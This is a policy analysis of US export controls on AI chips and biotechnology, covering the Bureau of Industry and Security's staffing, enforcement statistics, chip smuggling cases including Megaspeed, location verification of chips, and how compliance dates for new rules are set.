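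The Australia Group (2026) met in Paris from June 8 to 12, 2026, and its chair reported that all participants had reaffirmed their commitment. This suggests that the United States, which is a member, took part, and Congress's questions are not evidence that American officials have stayed away from the group. The chair's report does not establish whether BIS sent anyone or whether that person was a biologist. BIS's International Policy Office, which coordinated controls with allies, had no staff left by April.

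### Export rules and tests for dangerous knowledge

Export rules can also hinder efforts to prevent biological weapons. AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. For example, testers ask a model to plan how to acquire a pathogen, or try to get around its safeguards. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue that American companies can break the law by running such tests with foreign experts.

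The "deemed export" rule treats sharing controlled information with a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country, even if both people work in the same office. If a tester in Washington gets a model to produce an unpublished method for making a toxin and sends the transcript to a British colleague in California, that could count as an export to Britain. Many of the leading biosecurity experts are foreign, so a company may have to wait for a license, leave those experts out of testing or risk a penalty.

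BIS's own rules are less of an obstacle than this suggests. Companies can share much of the controlled biological information with nationals of Australia Group countries without a license. BIS extended that treatment to most listed pathogens and toxins in December 2023, but Curtin and colleagues note that it excluded ricin and saxitoxin. A Canadian who tests a model's knowledge of ricin, one of Bloomfield and colleagues' examples, may therefore still need a license. Under the State Department's stricter rules, which cover biological agents modified for military use, a company needs permission to share controlled technical data with nearly any foreigner.

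Licensing delays make the problem worse. Bloomfield and colleagues write that a license can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their tests in weeks. BIS took an average of 62 days in 2025. Both agencies can grant a license that covers repeated exchanges with named people for several years, so a company that plans ahead might have to wait only once.

American testers may also worry about a BIS rule against helping to develop biological weapons anywhere in the world. Bloomfield and colleagues believe honest safety testing does not break this rule, but want BIS to say so.

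The article explains a legal risk but does not report any test that a company canceled or weakened because of it. The best evidence that the problem is real is OpenAI's statement to the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". OpenAI has an interest in lighter regulation, but it also does this kind of testing.

OpenAI asked for a general authorization so that companies would not need individual licenses. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the agencies first publish guidance on which licenses to use and promise faster answers. The agencies would then create exceptions for approved organizations that screen their staff, keep records, accept audits and work only with people from low-risk countries. The guidance would take a few knowledgeable officials some weeks or months to write. The exceptions would require continuing work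 to approve and audit the organizations.

If a public chatbot gives controlled information to a foreign user, its developer may be responsible for an illegal export. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that this risk gives developers a reason to test their models carefully, which is an argument for keeping some legal pressure on them. An exemption limited to testing would preserve that reason, which a broad exemption for everything a model produces would remove.

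### Instruments, software or other agencies

Instruments are the easiest of these items for an export agency to control because they are physical goods with serial numbers, and customs officers can stop them. Supporters of the January 2025 rule also point to China's military. FDD's *New U.S. Export Controls Seek to Prevent China From Weaponizing Biotech* (2025), a brief from a national-security think tank, describes extensive ties between the People's Liberation Army and the biotechnology companies BGI and MGI Tech, and quotes a Chinese military textbook that calls biology a domain of "military struggle". Members of Congress have also urged the Commerce Department to control biotechnology exports as it does semiconductor exports, in a statement that Vote Smart reproduces.

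This is good evidence that China's military is interested in biology and can access civilian research, but weaker evidence that denying China these instruments would make much difference. Companies in Japan and Europe make similar machines, and the Australia Group did not adopt this control. Chinese laboratories can keep using the instruments they already own. The interim rule covers the machines and the technology for making them but not the data they produce, so a Chinese company could also send samples to a laboratory in a third country and receive the data electronically, much as it could rent AI chips abroad.

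Controlling design software would aim more directly at the dangerous capability. It could work for commercial software sold to known customers, especially if the Australia Group adopted the same rule. It could also plausibly cover the operating software for small DNA synthesizers, since one respondent warned in 2020 that hackers who could easily get it might disable the built-in screening. Most academic design tools are a poor target because they are already public. If BIS controlled only the unpublished ones, it would burden developers who keep their models private and give them a reason to publish.

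Rivera would give most of the task to health, energy and science agencies. They would work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to define which capabilities are dangerous, and funding agencies would review a narrow class of risky computer-based research before paying for it. Companies that sell custom DNA would screen orders, since a design usually has to be made into DNA before it can do harm. These measures could also reach people in the United States who misuse the technology, whom export controls mostly don't cover. But funding conditions do not bind a foreign military, and screening software may miss an AI-designed sequence that resembles no known threat. Rivera also notes that responsibility for biosecurity is spread across several agencies, so someone would have to coordinate them.

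The case for having science agencies handle published tools is stronger, because BIS has little legal power over these tools and few people who could judge them. BIS is better placed to handle instruments and sales to military users. It would still need to persuade the other countries that make the instruments to adopt the same limits, which is difficult without staff to negotiate.

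## Detecting and punishing violations

Some buyers will try to get controlled chips or laboratory instruments without a license. Export Enforcement has about 150 investigators and 25 officers abroad to find them, but its results also depend on how senior officials handle the cases its agents bring.

### From a tip to a penalty

A case can start with a tip. The Bureau of Industry and Security takes confidential reports of violations from anyone. It also encourages companies to report their own mistakes in a "voluntary self-disclosure", which reduces any penalty.

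Shipping data are another source of leads. Exporters tell the government what they are sending, what it is worth and who will receive it. Analysts look for orders that make little sense, such as 500 AI servers for a trading company that opened last year and has no data center.

BIS can then conduct an end-use check, in which an officer visits the buyer, compares serial numbers with the exporter's invoice and asks what the equipment is for. The officer usually needs the host government's cooperation. If BIS cannot complete a check, it can put the buyer on its Unverified List. Exporters can then no longer use license exceptions for that buyer and may need a signed statement from it before they ship.

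Even a successful check covers only one day, and the buyer could move the servers a week later. The buyer could also deceive the officer by showing empty cases with copied serial numbers. A check on a data center may confirm that every chip is in place but not reveal who rents the chips.

If the suspicion proves credible, agents collect contracts, bank records and messages, and an engineer works out whether the item needed a license. Agents can close a minor case with a warning letter. BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving that the company meant to break the law. The maximum is about $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, and it must prove the violation was willful. A conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation, according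 to the law firm Winston & Strawn.

### Enforcement figures for 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives these totals, which cover every kind of controlled item.

| Action | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|
| Checks before shipment | 54 |
| Checks after shipment | 1,786 |
| Shipments detained | 705 |
| Seizures | 232 |
| Warning letters | 455 |
| Civil cases completed | 53, with $108 million in penalties |
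| Criminal convictions | 65, with $171 million in fines, forfeitures and restitution |
| Orders denying export privileges after a conviction | 29 |

Officers stationed abroad did about 88% of the 1,840 checks, in 73 countries. If BIS already had 25 of these officers in fiscal 2025, they averaged about 65 checks each, or more than one a week, which left little time on each visit to trace a data center's customers.

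BIS counted $324 million in penalties for calendar 2025, up from $16 million the year before, and indictments rose from 112 to 162. As in earlier years, a few large cases dominate the totals. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, paid a $95 million civil penalty for supplying Chinese parties on the Entity List. That was 88% of all civil penalties for the year, and the other 52 cases averaged about $250,000 each. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for exporting chipmaking equipment to a listed company, more than double the civil total for 2025.

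These two cases concerned chipmaking tools. BIS does not break its figures down by technology, so the figures don't show how much effort went into AI chips. The first ten convictions on its list for fiscal 2025 include cases involving firearms for Mexico, a stolen-vehicle scheme and aircraft parts for Venezuela, but none involving AI chips. One of the ten concerned toxins and chemicals sent to China, and the defendant received five years of probation. The longest sentence among the ten, 16 years, was partly for conspiring to smuggle cocaine.

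### How many chips reach China

Nobody has counted the AI chips that reach China illegally. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers relied on public evidence, such as press reports, and had to judge how much smuggling went unreported.

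The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. The figure is a minimum because it includes only sales that reporters could document through contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew about the deals. At $300,000 for an eight-chip server, $1 billion would buy about 27,000 chips. Smugglers charge more than the normal price, so the real number could be lower.

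Court cases provide firmer evidence about individual schemes. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to illegally export $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China, allegedly through front companies in Southeast Asia. At the same assumed price, $2.5 billion would buy about 67,000 chips. BIS, one of the lead agencies in the investigation, calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. No court has yet decided the charges.

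Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. At eight chips each, the servers would hold about 7,300 chips, and nineteen schemes of that size would account for the think tank's whole median estimate for 2024. If smuggling is this concentrated, a few dozen well-chosen investigations matter more than the total number of inspections, and BIS's 1,840 checks could easily miss most of the smuggling.

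### The Entity List after October 2025

The End-User Review Committee decides which companies BIS adds to the Entity List. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The committee can act on a risk without proof that the company has already broken a rule.

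The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 465 parties to the Entity List in 2023 and, by its own count, 142 in 2025. Its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), published on October 9, contained 29 entries, three of which were addresses. BIS then made no additions for more than 13 months.

Senator Warren's July 2026 letter, as published by the Senate Banking Committee, gives two different counts of that year's additions to the Entity List. She wrote that BIS had added nobody since October 9, 2025, but later in the letter asked why there had been "only four additions" in 2026. The Federal Register supports the first count. She probably confused additions with the four Federal Register updates that the letter says BIS had issued in 2026, a figure for which she cited a list of all types of BIS notices. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) also found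 no additions after October 2025. BIS made its next additions, Megaspeed and six other companies, in November 2026.

A lack of staff does not explain the gap well. Export Administration lost up to a fifth of its people, which could have slowed additions but would not have stopped them. Much of the work was also already done. Warren cites a Reuters report that the government had held off listing more than 100 firms that officials considered security risks, including the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. She also quotes a Politico report that the administration had "blocked" BIS from listing them. Both reports concern decisions by senior officials and rely at least partly on unnamed sources. The officials may have found the evidence against some firms weak, but that is unlikely to be true of them all.

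Trade policy is a more likely reason. In November 2025, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) removed one entity and six aliases from the list and added none. The same day, the bureau published the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, a suspension it had agreed to during trade negotiations with China. An administration may reasonably judge that a trade truce is worth more than 100 listings, and hiring more investigators would not change that decision.

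The pause also makes enforcement harder. Smuggling networks keep moving to new intermediaries, so CSIS argues that a list that stops growing covers fewer of the relevant companies. Six of the seven enforcement actions CSIS counted in 2026 came from Entity List violations. These cases are relatively simple because the buyer's name is on a public list. If the buyer is an unlisted front company, agents may have to prove that the exporter knew who was behind it. Adding fewer companies now could therefore reduce the number of successful cases in a few years.

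### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company based in Singapore, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Before the November 2026 rule, exporters generally did not need a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, so BIS often had no application to review and had to rely on investigation.

The Commerce and Justice Departments described their investigation of Megaspeed in a joint statement on November 16, 2026, reported in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department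 then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Commerce paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of November 11, according to the same article, and none had become public by early December. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with the inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

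Former officials have made a broader accusation, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others interfered with investigations into chip smuggling. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), as quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), reports that dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025, and that investigators were so frustrated by the interference that they began sending cases to the FBI. "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said.

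Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026). Lutnick was due to testify about Nvidia on December 17.

The official timeline neither proves nor disproves the accusation. Commerce cannot prosecute anyone, so it often has to refer serious cases to the Justice Department, and pausing the civil inquiry keeps the two departments from interfering with each other. But investigators who thought their superiors were blocking a case would also have referred it. Commerce's records could help settle the matter if they show who requested each referral and whether superiors refused subpoenas or inspections that agents had proposed.

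Indictments rose in 2025, which is some evidence that enforcement as a whole did not stop. The rise is weak evidence about chip enforcement, because the total includes many unrelated cases and prosecutors may have based charges on investigations from earlier years.

BIS had enough people to open the Megaspeed inquiry, request the records and inspect the site. Staffing could still have affected the dozens of other cases, because agents were handling an average of 23 each. But if the former officials are right, new agents would have run into the same obstacle.

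The decision to add Megaspeed and the six other companies to the Entity List is easier to judge. BIS filed the rule on November 23, 2026, 17 months after the inspection and one week after the joint statement. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any chips had been diverted.

The Justice Department may have asked BIS to wait. Investigators sometimes avoid public action that would warn a suspect, but Megaspeed already knew about the inquiry because agents had interviewed its chief executive. BIS may also have obtained new evidence in 2026. If neither happened, the timing suggests that the listing depended more on public attention than on how long the work took.

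### Customer checks by sellers

BIS was pressing exporters to investigate their customers well before the remote-computing rule. Under the previous administration, its leaders said they were "asking the private sector to step up more than it has", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The current leadership issued similar guidance in May 2025, urging companies to protect their supply chains against "diversion tactics" and reminding them that they may not help with a transaction if they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A trade lawyer told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that even banks, which have long screened customers for sanctions and money laundering, had a "real need to get up to speed on export controls".

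Sellers can save BIS a great deal of work because they already talk to their customers and know what a normal order looks like, but they lose money when they refuse a sale. In the official account of the Megaspeed case, Nvidia stopped selling to the company only after Commerce had asked for its records. Commerce did not say whether the request caused Nvidia's decision, but the agency had been investigating Megaspeed for months by then.

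BIS therefore has to test the sellers' work. It could ask a sample of companies for the files on their largest new customers and compare the owners and addresses with government records. Reviewing twenty such files might reveal more about a seller's controls than reading its compliance policy, but it would require analysts who can trace foreign companies.

### Conditions on chips for China

BIS's January 2026 rule, which opened case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200, makes companies responsible for several checks. It covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, which excludes Nvidia's B200.

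The exporter has to show that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips to confirm their performance, and that the buyer has procedures to stop unauthorized people from using them remotely. The exporter also has to certify that the sales will not leave American customers short. For a given product, the total computing power it sends to China cannot exceed half of what it ships to US customers.

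The laboratory test saves BIS the most work, because the agency no longer needs its own engineers to measure each product. Officials still have to make sure that the laboratory is independent and that the chips it tested are the ones the company ships. They can use sales and customs records to check compliance with the volume limit. If a company sells 600,000 units of a chip to US customers, it can send up to 300,000 units of it to China. But the company could overstate its US sales by counting chips that its US customers later send abroad.

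The buyer's procedures are much harder to verify because the chips are in China, so BIS mostly has to trust the buyer's promises about them. American officers need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a site there, and they cannot easily learn who logs in to a Chinese data center.

### Location verification in chips

One way to check a chip's location is to have a trusted server send it a message and time the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there.

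The chip has to sign its answer digitally with a secret key stored inside it. Otherwise any computer in Singapore could reply in the chip's place. A smuggler who copied the key could still fool the system.

A fast reply can rule out a distant location, but a slow or missing reply does not prove that the chip has moved, because internet traffic can be rerouted or delayed and operators sometimes disconnect machines for repairs. In a hypothetical system that monitors 100,000 chips, a false-alarm rate of 1% would wrongly flag 1,000 of them. If those chips were in 100 different data centers, BIS could check them all in 100 visits, a manageable addition to the 1,840 checks it made in fiscal 2025. If the same number of alarms came from 100 new sites every month, it would need 1,200 visits a year.

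The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, proposed requiring some form of location verification for advanced chips. The technology could save officers many routine visits and direct them to the most suspicious sites. But chips already sold may lack the necessary features, and location verification cannot detect when a Chinese company rents a chip that has never left Malaysia.

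### Help from partner governments

American agents have no police powers in Singapore or Malaysia, so they depend on local authorities to enter a building, question staff and obtain company records. The joint inspection of Megaspeed shows that this arrangement can work. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its annual report that new trade agreements require several countries to align with US controls and coordinate on enforcement.

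A partner government enforces its own laws, which may cover different conduct. Singapore's police investigated Megaspeed's former chief executive over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They found insufficient evidence of an offense but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, according to The Straits Times. Singapore was still investigating the company and six other people. The finding concerned Singaporean offenses, so it does not settle whether anyone broke US export rules.

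Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to get a permit before exporting or transshipping US-made AI chips, which gives its officials a chance to catch suspicious shipments before they leave. BIS could use the permit records to find deals that don't appear in American shipping data, especially when goods change hands several times in Southeast Asia. BIS would still need to know how thoroughly Malaysian officials check the applications.

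The US license requirement took effect for both countries in November 2026. It lets BIS see many proposed sales before the chips leave, including sales to new companies that BIS would previously have found only through shipping data, but it also gives the licensing branch more work.

Cooperation also requires staff in Washington to share intelligence, explain changes in US rules and follow up on requests, but BIS's International Policy Office had no staff by April 2026. The extra officers BIS wants abroad would help with inspections, but they would need someone at headquarters to answer their questions.

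### Whether higher penalties can replace inspections

BIS presents its larger penalties as "restoring the power of deterrence". The economic argument is that companies consider both the size of a penalty and the chance of paying it. A 1% chance of losing $100 million costs the same on average as a 10% chance of losing $10 million. An agency that can inspect only a few shipments can therefore try to compensate with heavier fines.

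The legal maximum limits how much fines can deter violations. Suppose a company makes a $4 million profit on an illegal sale worth $10 million. The largest civil fine based on the transaction's value is twice that value, or $20 million. If the company cares only about money, the fine deters it only when the chance of paying is above 20%, because 20% of $20 million is $4 million. In general, the chance has to be more than half of the profit margin. Smuggling can be very profitable, and it seems unlikely that BIS catches one illegal chip sale in five.

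Large American companies have other reasons to comply. They could lose their export privileges or government contracts, and their executives could go to prison. Every major exporter probably noticed the $252 million penalty against Applied Materials. It was the legal maximum, which implies that the shipments were worth about $126 million. Heavy fines do much less to deter a shell company with no assets, whose owners can close it and open another. Investigators have to find those owners, and some live in countries that will not extradite them.

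CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that fines have risen while government training and outreach have slowed. Companies therefore need stronger compliance programs, and pending legislation could raise fines further. Smugglers do not need government guidance because they already intend to break the rules. The burden on industry that Powers describes is heaviest for companies that want to obey the rules but cannot afford specialist lawyers. A small cloud company may not know whether two of its sites count as "linked data centers" under the 2026 rule. If it cannot get an answer from BIS, it can either turn away lawful customers or risk a penalty for an honest mistake.

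Higher penalties could also affect voluntary disclosures. According to Winston & Strawn, BIS said in older guidance that fewer than 3% of these disclosures had led to a civil penalty, and a company that came forward could have the maximum penalty halved in less serious cases. Heavier fines make that discount more valuable. But if companies doubt that BIS will be lenient, some will keep quiet, and BIS, which has few inspectors, would lose one of its cheapest sources of information.

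## Setting a compliance date

Companies are most likely to make honest mistakes in the first weeks after a rule changes, while they are still working out which products and customers it covers. BIS can give them time by delaying the compliance date. But a delay also helps the buyers BIS wants to stop, who can order as much as possible before the deadline.

How much those buyers gain depends on the product. Suppose a data center normally buys 1,000 AI chips a month and learns that its supplier will need a license in four months. If the supplier has plenty in stock and the data center triples its orders, it receives 12,000 chips before the deadline instead of 4,000. If the supplier is nearly sold out and can supply only 10% more, the data center gets 400 extra chips.

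A buyer needs only one copy of a program or a set of model weights, so a single day's delay is enough to download it, although the buyer may miss later versions. A customer cannot store rented computing time but can use it to train a model before the deadline and keep the model.

### Six ways to time a rule

An agency can combine several of these choices in one rule.

| Choice | What companies get | What the agency gets | What a buyer racing the deadline gets |
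|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect | No time to prepare | The restriction starts at once, but so do the questions and applications | Very little, unless news of the rule leaks |
| One delayed compliance date | Time to classify products and apply for licenses | Time to train staff and answer questions | The whole delay to buy without a license |
| Different dates for different duties | More time for the slowest tasks | An early start on the most urgent restrictions, but more dates to explain | Little, if the limits on sales come first |
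| Savings clause | Permission to finish shipments already under way | Fewer emergency requests about goods at sea | A reason to rush goods onto a ship or plane |
| Temporary general license | Permission to continue stated activities until a stated date | A way to restrict new business without disrupting existing users | Little, if it covers only existing equipment |
| Comment period after publication | A chance to report problems | Corrections from people who know the business | No extra time, but hints about what may change |

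When BIS relaxes a control, making the change effective immediately causes few problems because nobody needs time to prepare for it. For example, the program for approving data centers in advance took effect on October 2, 2024, the day BIS published it.

BIS can also shorten a delay for particular companies. It gave exporters 30 days before most of its October 2023 chip rule took effect. Within a week of the rule's release, Nvidia told investors that the government had made the license requirement effective immediately for several of its chips. These included the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia's Chinese customers lost their chance to stock up on those two chips, while other exporters kept the 30 days.

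A temporary general license is most useful when a sudden ban would harm people who already own the equipment. After adding the Chinese telecoms company Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, BIS issued one for 90 days so that, among other things, phone companies could keep existing Huawei networks running. Several renewals kept the license in force until August 2020.

An open-ended permission is less useful to companies because they can't plan around it. In guidance that Holland & Knight (2026) analyzed, BIS wrote that "bona fide operators of data centers" who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice". The law firm points out that BIS did not define a bona fide operator. A company deciding whether to sign a three-year contract for computing power could not tell from this guidance whether the permission covered it, or for how long.

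BIS gave some chip designers a more gradual transition in its January 2025 rule for chip factories. The rule presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled unless their designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Taking Stock*, designers based in Taiwan and some partner countries could count as authorized if they agreed to certain requirements, but after April 13, 2026, they would keep that status only if they had applied to BIS for approval within the past 180 days. They had about 15 months to prepare, and a designer that applied on time would not lose its status just because BIS took a few months to decide. BIS later moved the April date back by more than eight months, in a rule scheduled for publication four days before the deadline (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

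### Why BIS can skip notice and comment

The Administrative Procedure Act sets the usual procedure for making federal rules. An agency publishes a proposal, accepts public comments and considers them before issuing the final rule. The rule usually can't take effect until at least 30 days later.

Section 1762 of ECRA exempts BIS from all of these steps. BIS relied on that section in November 2026 when it extended the suspension of its Affiliates Rule without first asking for comments. BIS can therefore choose whether to delay an export rule, unless another law requires a delay.

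The main argument for the exemption is that buyers learn from a proposal what the agency plans to restrict. The proposal for the gene-synthesis software control gave buyers eleven months' warning. If BIS had given the same warning for AI chips, a buyer with enough money could have built up a large stock.

News of a rule can get out early even if BIS issues it without first proposing it. The Information reported that Commerce was finalizing a "long-awaited" rule on remote access before BIS released it. A Chinese AI company that followed the news could have rented more computing power or ordered chips through a data center before the rule came out. An exporter reading the same article knew roughly what was coming but had no text to check its products and customers against.

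Companies also lose the chance to point out mistakes before they have to obey a rule. An engineer might notice that BIS has not defined "detector", or a cloud company might notice that a threshold counts the same machines twice. If BIS learns of a mistake only after the rule takes effect, then until BIS corrects it, companies have to follow the faulty version or apply for licenses they may not need.

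Small companies also lose a protection under the Regulatory Flexibility Act. Agencies must study how some rules will affect small businesses, but only if the law also requires them to propose the rule and take comments. BIS therefore did no such study when it extended the suspension. A large chipmaker can send lawyers to explain its problems to BIS, but a startup that makes cytometers may not hear about a rule until it has taken effect.

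BIS is also under less pressure to answer the comments it does receive. When it extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, more than 13 months after publishing the rule, it wrote that it would consider the comments in later rulemakings. It did not need the comments to extend the suspension, but companies still did not know whether it would accept their objections. They would also find it hard to force an answer in court, because ECRA exempts export rules from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review.

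Comments after publication can still lead to changes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it issued its rule for chip factories, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), "in response to requests from the public" for more procedures for checking customers. But BIS decides when to make changes, and companies have to obey the existing rule until then.

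### The AI Diffusion Rule's schedule

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect a week before President Trump returned to office, but companies did not have to comply with it for another four months.

| Date | What was due |
|---|---|
| January 13, 2025 | The rule took effect |
| January 15, 2025 | BIS published it in the Federal Register |
| May 15, 2025 | Companies had to comply with most of the rule, and comments were due |
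| June 16, 2025 | Shipments under way on May 15 had to be complete |
| January 15, 2026 | Approved data centers had to meet the remaining security duties |

BIS said it was imposing new worldwide requirements on a fast-changing industry, so it delayed compliance to give companies time to "familiarize themselves with the rule" and comment on it.

Companies would have needed much of that time. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, for each of many countries, BIS would have presumed approval of licenses until chip exports there reached a set allowance, and then denied further applications. An exporter had to find out which allowance applied to each customer and whether the customer could use a license exception instead. Customers in the same country would also have competed for its allowance, which gave them another reason to order early.

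Comments and compliance were due on the same day, so BIS would have had no time to correct the rule in response to the last comments before companies had to obey it. If BIS had closed the comment period on March 16, it would have had 60 days to read the comments and fix the most serious problems. Companies would have had only 60 days to study a long and complicated rule, but they could still have reported problems they found later.

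The schedule also left decisions about changes to the next administration. One official told Export Compliance Daily that she fully expected it might make changes in response to comments. The early effective date did little for exporters, but it meant that the incoming administration had to act to get rid of the rule, as it later did.

The savings clause gave very little help to buyers trying to beat the deadline. It covered only goods that were aboard a ship, plane or other carrier on May 15 to fill actual orders, and that reached their destination by June 16. An order placed on May 14 for chips that were still in a warehouse the next day would not have qualified. The 32 days were enough for most sea voyages, but a serious delay at a port could have left an exporter needing a license for goods that had nearly arrived.

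The duties delayed until January 2026 were baseline security obligations for approved data centers, according to JD Supra (2025). Upgrading security at a working data center can take much longer than filing a form, since the operator may have to buy equipment and train guards. But under this schedule, an approved operator could have received chips for eight months before it had to meet those obligations. BIS could have reduced the risk during that gap by first approving the operators with the best existing security.

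### The November 2026 rule's schedule

BIS gave sellers almost no time to prepare for the November 2026 rule. Its announcement was dated Sunday, November 15, and the rule took effect on Thursday, November 19. From then on, companies needed licenses for chips going to the five additional countries, and for chips they knew would supply large amounts of computing power to covered Chinese customers, unless an exemption applied.

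| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| About December 19, 2026 | The 30 days for qualifying shipments under way end |
| January 19, 2027 | Comments are due |
| February 17, 2027 | Data centers already serving covered customers need a license to continue |

The 30 days let qualifying shipments already in transit reach their buyers. Morrison Foerster notes that this protection is conditional, so an exporter has to check that each shipment qualifies. Comments are due on January 19 rather than January 18, probably because the 60-day comment period ends on a federal holiday. BIS then has only four weeks to correct problems for data-center operators before their deadline. Sellers of new chips have had to comply with the rule since November.

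The 90-day deadline applies to data centers that were providing large amounts of computing power to covered customers before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule. BIS wrote that those wishing to continue had to obtain a license by then or "face future export restrictions".

There are good reasons to give existing data centers more time than sellers. A seller can hold back a shipment while it applies for a license, but an operator that cuts off a customer may break a contract and suddenly halt the customer's business. Many operators may also have planned around BIS's earlier advice that providing remote computing was not an export.

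The delay could be valuable to a large Chinese AI company. BIS's former control on model weights had a threshold of 10^26 operations, which about 32,500 H100s can perform in 90 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. A customer already renting that many chips could train a model that reaches this threshold before the deadline. A customer renting just over the 758-H100 threshold could perform only about 2% as many operations in that time.

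The operator must have the license by February 17, not just have applied for it, so the 90 days include BIS's review, and the operator can't control how long that takes. The chip factory rule was more lenient, because a designer could keep its status for a time by applying.

BIS may have threatened future restrictions rather than fines because its power over existing services is uncertain. If providing computing services is not an export, BIS's clearest option is to stop the data center from getting more chips. Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data-center projects as "contestable". If BIS considers some of those projects past violations, an operator has to judge whether applying for a license could expose it to a penalty.

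BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status under US export rules. It did not set a deadline for foreign governments, so officials in Malaysia or Brazil do not know how soon they have to improve their own checks.

### How long the delay should be

The right length for the compliance period depends on what companies and the agency have to do before the rule can work, and which of those tasks they can do at the same time.

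In a hypothetical case, BIS needs 30 days to write guidance on a new instrument control and 60 days to update its forms. After reading the guidance, exporters need 45 days to classify their products and check their customers, and BIS then takes 40 days to decide on license applications. Exporters need 115 days in total, because BIS can update the forms during the other steps. If BIS publishes the guidance with the rule, exporters need only 85 days.

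An agency can shorten the delay before a compliance date by writing answers to likely questions before it announces the rule and testing them on colleagues who did not draft it. Staff will still miss some questions, particularly if they have never worked in the industry, so BIS would need people available to answer companies in the first weeks.

Forms are easy to overlook when setting a compliance date. US exporters file shipment details electronically, and each filing includes a code for the license or exception the exporter is using. The AI Diffusion Rule created two new kinds of approved data center, so the filing system needed two new codes. A government notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, described them to exporters. If the codes are late, a company with permission to ship may be unable to file correctly. A mistake in the form can also make it harder for analysts to count the chips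 sent to each country.

Hiring takes longer because BIS has to advertise a job, choose someone, complete any security checks and train the new officer, so it should start well before it publishes a rule. The laboratory-instrument rule took effect the day after its release, so unless BIS had already arranged for more reviewers, its existing staff had to handle the extra applications. If an agency cannot hire in time, it could cover fewer products at first and add the others once it has enough staff.

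Companies can begin some ownership checks before a rule appears, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already expects them to know their customers. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* lists warning signs that BIS published in 2025, including a customer whose headquarters the seller cannot identify and a data center that cannot confirm it has the infrastructure to use the chips. BIS's January 2026 rule on chips for China also required applicants to list remote users who are located in China, Russia and several other places, or who have owners there. A company that already kept such records would need less time to comply with the November rule.

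The hardest cases may take most of the time. Suppose a cloud company has 300 customers. Checking who owns a customer takes two hours for 270 of them and 20 hours for the other 30, which belong to chains of foreign companies. The total is 1,140 hours, more than half of it spent on a tenth of the customers. Four employees who each spend 35 hours a week on the checks would finish in about eight weeks. BIS could shorten the checks by explaining what a company should do if a foreign register does not disclose the owner.

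Contracts can delay compliance even after a company has finished its checks. An operator may have no right to demand ownership records from a customer, or may have to give 60 days' notice before ending the service. To stop by February 17, an operator with that notice period would have to notify its customers by December 19, probably before it knew whether BIS would grant a license. It could give conditional notice if the contract allows this, but the customer might switch providers anyway.

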